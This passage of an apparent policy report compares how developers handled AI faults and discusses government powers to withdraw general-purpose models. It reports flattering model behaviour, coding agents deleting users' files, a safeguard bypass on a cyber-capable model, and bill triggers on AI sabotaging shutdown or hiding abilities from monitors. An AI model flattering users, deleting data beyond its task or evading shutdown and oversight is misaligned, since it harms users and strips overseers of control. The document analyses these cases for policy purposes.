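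| Case | Who noticed | Days to acknowledgement | Days to repair | Remedy | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: flattery | Some testers before release, then users | 4 | 2 for a partial fix, about 4 for the full one | New instructions, then rollback | Users, experts, former executives, journalists |
| Claude Code: lower effort | Users | 50 | 34 | Return to the old setting | Cancellations and public criticism |
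| Claude Code: lost reasoning | Users | 28 | 15 | Bug fix | Cancellations and public criticism |
| Claude Code: length limit | Users, then Anthropic's wider tests | 7 | 4 | Removal of the instruction | Cancellations and public criticism |
| GPT-5.6: deleted files | OpenAI's staff before release, then users | At most 7 | At most 42 | New instructions, checks on deletions, more training | Widely shared posts and press coverage |

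Anthropic and OpenAI both acted quickly once they were convinced there was a problem. Most of the delay in the Claude Code case came earlier, while Anthropic was trying to reproduce the faults or hoping that users would accept the new default. There is little to dispute when a fault is as clear and embarrassing as GPT-4o's flattery. The file deletions were just as embarrassing, but OpenAI had to build new checks instead of reversing an update.

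Anthropic fixed all three faults before it fully explained any of them, so users got better results sooner than the acknowledgement dates suggest. But people who had relied on Claude Code in late March did not learn until 23 April that a bug might have affected their work, which some may have wanted to check.

Developers should not act on every complaint. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an earlier review of complaints about Codex, examined reports that the tool had become slower. Measurements showed that response times had generally improved, although in a few sessions the model was retrying tasks with longer time limits. Reversing a recent update in response to these complaints could have made the tool slower. The review also found that the model sometimes deleted and recreated a file when an edit failed, which could cause problems if the process was interrupted.

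These cases are known mainly because the companies chose to describe them. They leave out faults that users never noticed, complaints that a company wrongly dismissed, and faults that it repaired without telling anyone. Including the first two would make developers look slower, while including the third might make them look faster, so the direction of the bias is unclear. The cases are stronger evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can act within days than that they usually do.

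Developers could help by publishing a log of every confirmed fault, with the dates of the first complaint, the decision to act and the repair. Outsiders could then calculate the typical delay. The log would omit complaints that the company had dismissed, so an auditor would need to inspect a sample of those too.

### What business customers can do

A business can stop using a faulty model, but it may also be able to keep using an older version. Many developers offer their models through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Through version pinning, the customer can often request a particular dated version instead of whatever the developer currently supplies under the product's name. The model supplied under one name can change several times a year, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the year after launch.

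Pinning a model version would have helped to different degrees in the three cases. A business using a fixed, earlier version of GPT-4o through the API should have avoided the flattery. A company that stayed with GPT-5.5 would have avoided any extra risk from GPT-5.6, but not the general danger of letting software delete files. Pinning a Claude model would not have helped Claude Code's users, because the faults were in the program around the model. Customers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

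Anyone who wants stable behaviour therefore has to control the program, its settings and its instructions as well as the model. This can be difficult when the supplier changes models automatically. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that an Anthropic safety system had switched the developer to an older model, Opus 4.8, before the deletion, and that the switch may have contributed. A business should at least record which model version handled each task, or it may be unable to tell whether a new fault came from the supplier or its own changes.

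A customer who stays on one version also keeps its old faults, and its performance can drift as the customer's work changes. Customers could sensibly save a few hundred typical tasks with known good answers, run them on each new version, and move a small group of staff to it first. That is too few tasks to detect a 3% drop reliably, but they would probably reveal a large one. For coding agents, a sandbox and backups that the agent cannot reach matter more than the choice of version, because one bad command can do all the damage.

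Switching supplier gives a customer some bargaining power, as Anthropic's cancelled subscriptions suggest, but it protects less well against faults that competing products share. Besides the case in Tom's Hardware, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A programmer who left OpenAI for Anthropic because of the GPT-5.6 deletions would still need backups. The new model may also respond differently to the customer's existing instructions, so the customer has to test everything again.

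Pinning works only while the developer keeps the old version running. On 31 July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 would leave Codex on 31 August for people who signed in with a ChatGPT account, according to its *Белешке о издању* (2026), the Serbian edition of its release notes. It recommended GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model in the same family as Sol, as the replacement. Renascence reported the fix for the deletions about three weeks after the announcement, so a cautious team that had stayed on GPT-5.4 had to prepare to move to the affected model family while that family's safety was still in question.

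Those customers could still use GPT-5.4 through the API, or in Codex by signing in with an API key, though that meant changing how they connected and probably how they paid. A month may be enough for a small programming team to test a replacement, but a hospital that wanted to repeat Mass General Brigham's silent test of Epic's sepsis model would need much longer, since that test lasted five and a half months.

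Developers have good reasons to retire models, because each version takes up computing capacity and old ones may lack newer protections. Customers with a lot at stake should therefore negotiate the notice period before they build on a model, and ask to keep the old version until its replacement passes an agreed test. A business can avoid losing a model by downloading its parameters and running it itself, but it then has to handle repairs and security. Even a generous contract may not protect a customer when a government intervenes, as one did when Anthropic had to withdraw models.

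## Government orders and powers to withdraw general-purpose models

On 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for all customers worldwide, three days after launch. A government can therefore take a general-purpose model out of use within hours. It is much harder to show that the US government had good evidence for its decision, and hardly anyone outside the administration could check it. The EU has had a formal power to withdraw such models since August 2026, and American politicians and companies have proposed other withdrawal powers.

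### What the June order required

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order in a letter that reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday.

Reports disagree about what the letter demanded. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) presents it as a shutdown order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a directive to suspend access for foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff. Bloomberg obtained the letter's text, which News Times quotes in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The quoted text required Anthropic to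 obtain a licence before exporting either model or releasing it to any "foreign person", or face criminal and civil penalties. It did not explicitly order a shutdown or a suspension. Until Anthropic had a licence, the requirement amounted to a ban on foreign use, but the quoted text did not stop American citizens in the United States from using Fable 5.

Anthropic complied by turning the models off for everyone worldwide, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It is hard to see how the company could have kept a public service running that evening.

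An earlier phone call probably explains some of the confusion. The Fox Business article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to Anthropic who said officials first asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details. If so, the government first asked informally for a shutdown, then issued a narrower legal order.

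### A doubtful legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs an export licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

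The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Canadians and Britons. More fundamentally, using a model over the internet may not be an export, because the user sends a question and receives an answer while the model stays where it is. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

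Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify as such information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical, because the letter targeted the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers would help to make. It also considers the argument that a rival could copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions. Under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the US a program's compiled code is not an export, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, access to a model should not count as an export just because someone might use it to copy the model's abilities.

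No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Disputed evidence

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sources close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything.

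Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested the claim, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed its view that the threat was overstated, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it made a specific claim that the government could have tested, and the government does not seem to have published anything that contradicts it. Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government may have had secret intelligence about who was trying to use the flaw. That would change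 this assessment, but outsiders cannot evaluate it.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when he was asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

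The letter identified a legal category of risk, diversion to foreign military intelligence, but gave no facts to support it. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for those facts. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), also asked what would justify lifting the order and who would decide. The next day, President Trump said he did not see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the recklessness his officials had described.

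### How access returned

On 26 June a second letter allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, and allowed access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day.

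In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also promised the government more access to important new models before release. To fix the flaw, Anthropic trained a better filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. The company says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. Hospitals face a similar trade-off when they adjust an alert threshold, but this change reached every user in the world at once.

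The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the June letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane is not a neutral observer, because it represented Legion, but the published terms confirm its description.

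### Was speed worth the disruption?

The best argument for the order is its speed. If someone finds a way to turn a public model into a powerful hacking tool, attackers may use it the same day, and a month of consultation would be too late. The order came about 24 hours after Amazon's warning. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so most customers had an alternative. Officials also believed the company was not taking them seriously, and a request has little force if the company can ignore it.

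But the order had no end date, and a suspension that might last for months needs much stronger evidence than a short one. Legion told the court that losing Fable 5 was making its business less viable.

Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt new releases. That argument is strong only if the flaw was as minor as Anthropic says. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two policy analysts who usually favour light regulation, expect unexplained orders to make companies delay new models (R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026)). Customers who find a flaw might also hesitate to report it if doing so could lead to the withdrawal of a tool they depend on.

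Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes a permanent review agency built around CAISI. For an urgent threat, the agency would spend up to 72 hours checking the claim, then issue a temporary order and explain it in writing within 30 days. The remedy would depend on the danger, so a narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

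Sceptics doubt that anyone can evaluate such a model in three days when developers spend months testing theirs. Rasser replies that the agency would check one specific claim against tests it had run before release. This is persuasive, but CAISI has only about 30 staff. His plan also seems to leave the model running during the 72 hours, when a real attack would be most likely. An immediate suspension might be better, expiring after 72 hours unless the reviewers confirm the danger.

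### The EU's power to recall a model

In the EU, the European Commission and its AI Office supervise general-purpose models directly, under powers separate from the rules for high-risk systems such as medical devices. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or have outsiders test it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

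On 11 September a journalist asked about recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents had misused outside websites. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

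The Commission had not used the power by then. It had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, mostly ones it had no informal contact with, and would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them. A recall would have been major news, so it probably hasn't ordered one since.

The EU's process is slower than the American one but gives the company more chance to respond. Before issuing an order, the Commission usually holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, and the Commission can make these binding. Anthropic also made commitments in June, but only after its models were offline. A European order would probably disrupt fewer people outside the EU, because a company can block a country much more easily than it can check each user's nationality. The Commission has not yet shown that it can act quickly when it needs to.

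### American proposals

The table compares three American proposals with the powers that already exist.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Court review | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Commerce Secretary | Only if someone sues afterwards | Lifted on 30 June; can return |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the developer's duties or a serious systemic risk | European Commission | EU courts, afterwards | In force since August 2026; apparently no recall yet |
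| AI Kill Switch Act | A listed incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal appeals court, afterwards | Bill introduced in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | An emergency involving a dangerous model | The state | Not specified in the governor's summary | Recommendations, with no bill yet |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Before the order | Leaked draft, under revision |

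Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving two of its models (Rep. Lieu's office's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The House does not appear to have voted on it.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Developers would have to be able to shut such a system down, and the Secretary could order a proportionate response after any of these incidents:

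- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its developer or operator loses control of it, for example because it pursues a goal that neither of them intended.

The bill would probably not have authorised the June order, because its list of incidents does not include researchers getting around a safeguard and its definition excludes structured testing. The last trigger is very broad. It includes ignoring instructions in a "high-stakes context", which might cover a coding agent that deletes a company's live database. The department could then intervene over a fault that OpenAI was already repairing, though it would have to respond proportionately.

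A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. Rasser's plan instead cancels orders when officials miss a deadline, which gives them a much better reason to examine the evidence. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Breaking an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

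One useful provision would require the company to preserve the model's parameters and records after an order. Like the EU's ban on altering evidence, this would let investigators examine the faulty version later. Under the bill, the department would also consider milder measures, such as disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version.

California's recommendations, published on 18 November, are broader and vaguer. The state would set safety standards, require independent testing and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) does not say which official would order a shutdown or what would count as an emergency. These details matter more than the power itself, since a loosely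 defined emergency could lead to another dispute like the one in June. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would require the government to persuade a court before blocking a model. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, possibly including any that California passes. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

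A judge would have forced the government to show its evidence in June, and American courts can issue temporary orders within days or even hours. The draft's weakness is that it requires proof of an imminent catastrophe. Earlier in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessment found to pose "unacceptable risks". An imminent catastrophe is much harder to prove than an unacceptable risk, especially for a model that has just gone on sale.

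### Why these powers do not suit drift

Emergency powers are for sudden, severe dangers, and a single demonstration of the danger may justify using them. Drift is usually slow, and proving it can require outcomes from hundreds or thousands of patients. A stroke program that missed a few more blockages each month would not trigger an emergency order in California or under Anthropic's draft. It would also fall outside the federal bill, which covers only very expensive systems.

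There is also little reason to skip a hearing when a fault develops over months. The manufacturer has time to respond, hospitals can suspend the program at their own sites, and a regulator can compare the harm from the fault with the harm from withdrawal.

That comparison is much harder for a general-purpose model, which may sit behind thousands of unrelated products. Withdrawing a model over a flaw in its cybersecurity safeguards could disable a hospital's note-writing software, even if that software was working well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses in June to find every tool that used the withdrawn models, directly or indirectly, and warned that a substitute might need new validation. Authorities therefore have more reason to restrict one ability of such a model before withdrawing it entirely.

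### When the weights are public

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled access to the models. Their weights, the learned parameters that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy, were not public. Some developers publish their models' weights, and nobody can reliably recall the copies people download.

A government could still order the developer to remove the download, tell cloud companies to stop running the model and forbid businesses under its jurisdiction from using it. This would stop most ordinary commercial use there, but it would do little about private copies, copies abroad or people willing to break the law. Those people are the main concern if the danger is deliberate misuse. A repair like Anthropic's would not stop them either, because anyone running their own copy can leave out the filter.

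Existing and proposed American powers also have gaps for models with published weights. Export rules exempt some widely distributed software, and that exemption might cover published weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that offer a system through a hosted or similar service, so it might not cover a developer that only published weights. When updating the bill's definitions, the department would have to consider how developers release their weights, but it would not have to include developers that only publish them.

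Public weights also affect whether withdrawing a closed model is worthwhile. Anthropic says other models could reproduce the Amazon findings, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of models with downloadable weights. If Anthropic is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used Kimi instead. The House members had asked Lutnick about this possibility.

A government that wants to be able to withdraw a model with dangerous abilities has to act before the weights are released, so testing before release matters much more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. Drift is less of a problem, because a hospital running its own copy has good reason to stop using a model that no longer works well for its patients. The hospital needs a warning and perhaps a corrected version, but the developer may have no record of who downloaded the old one.
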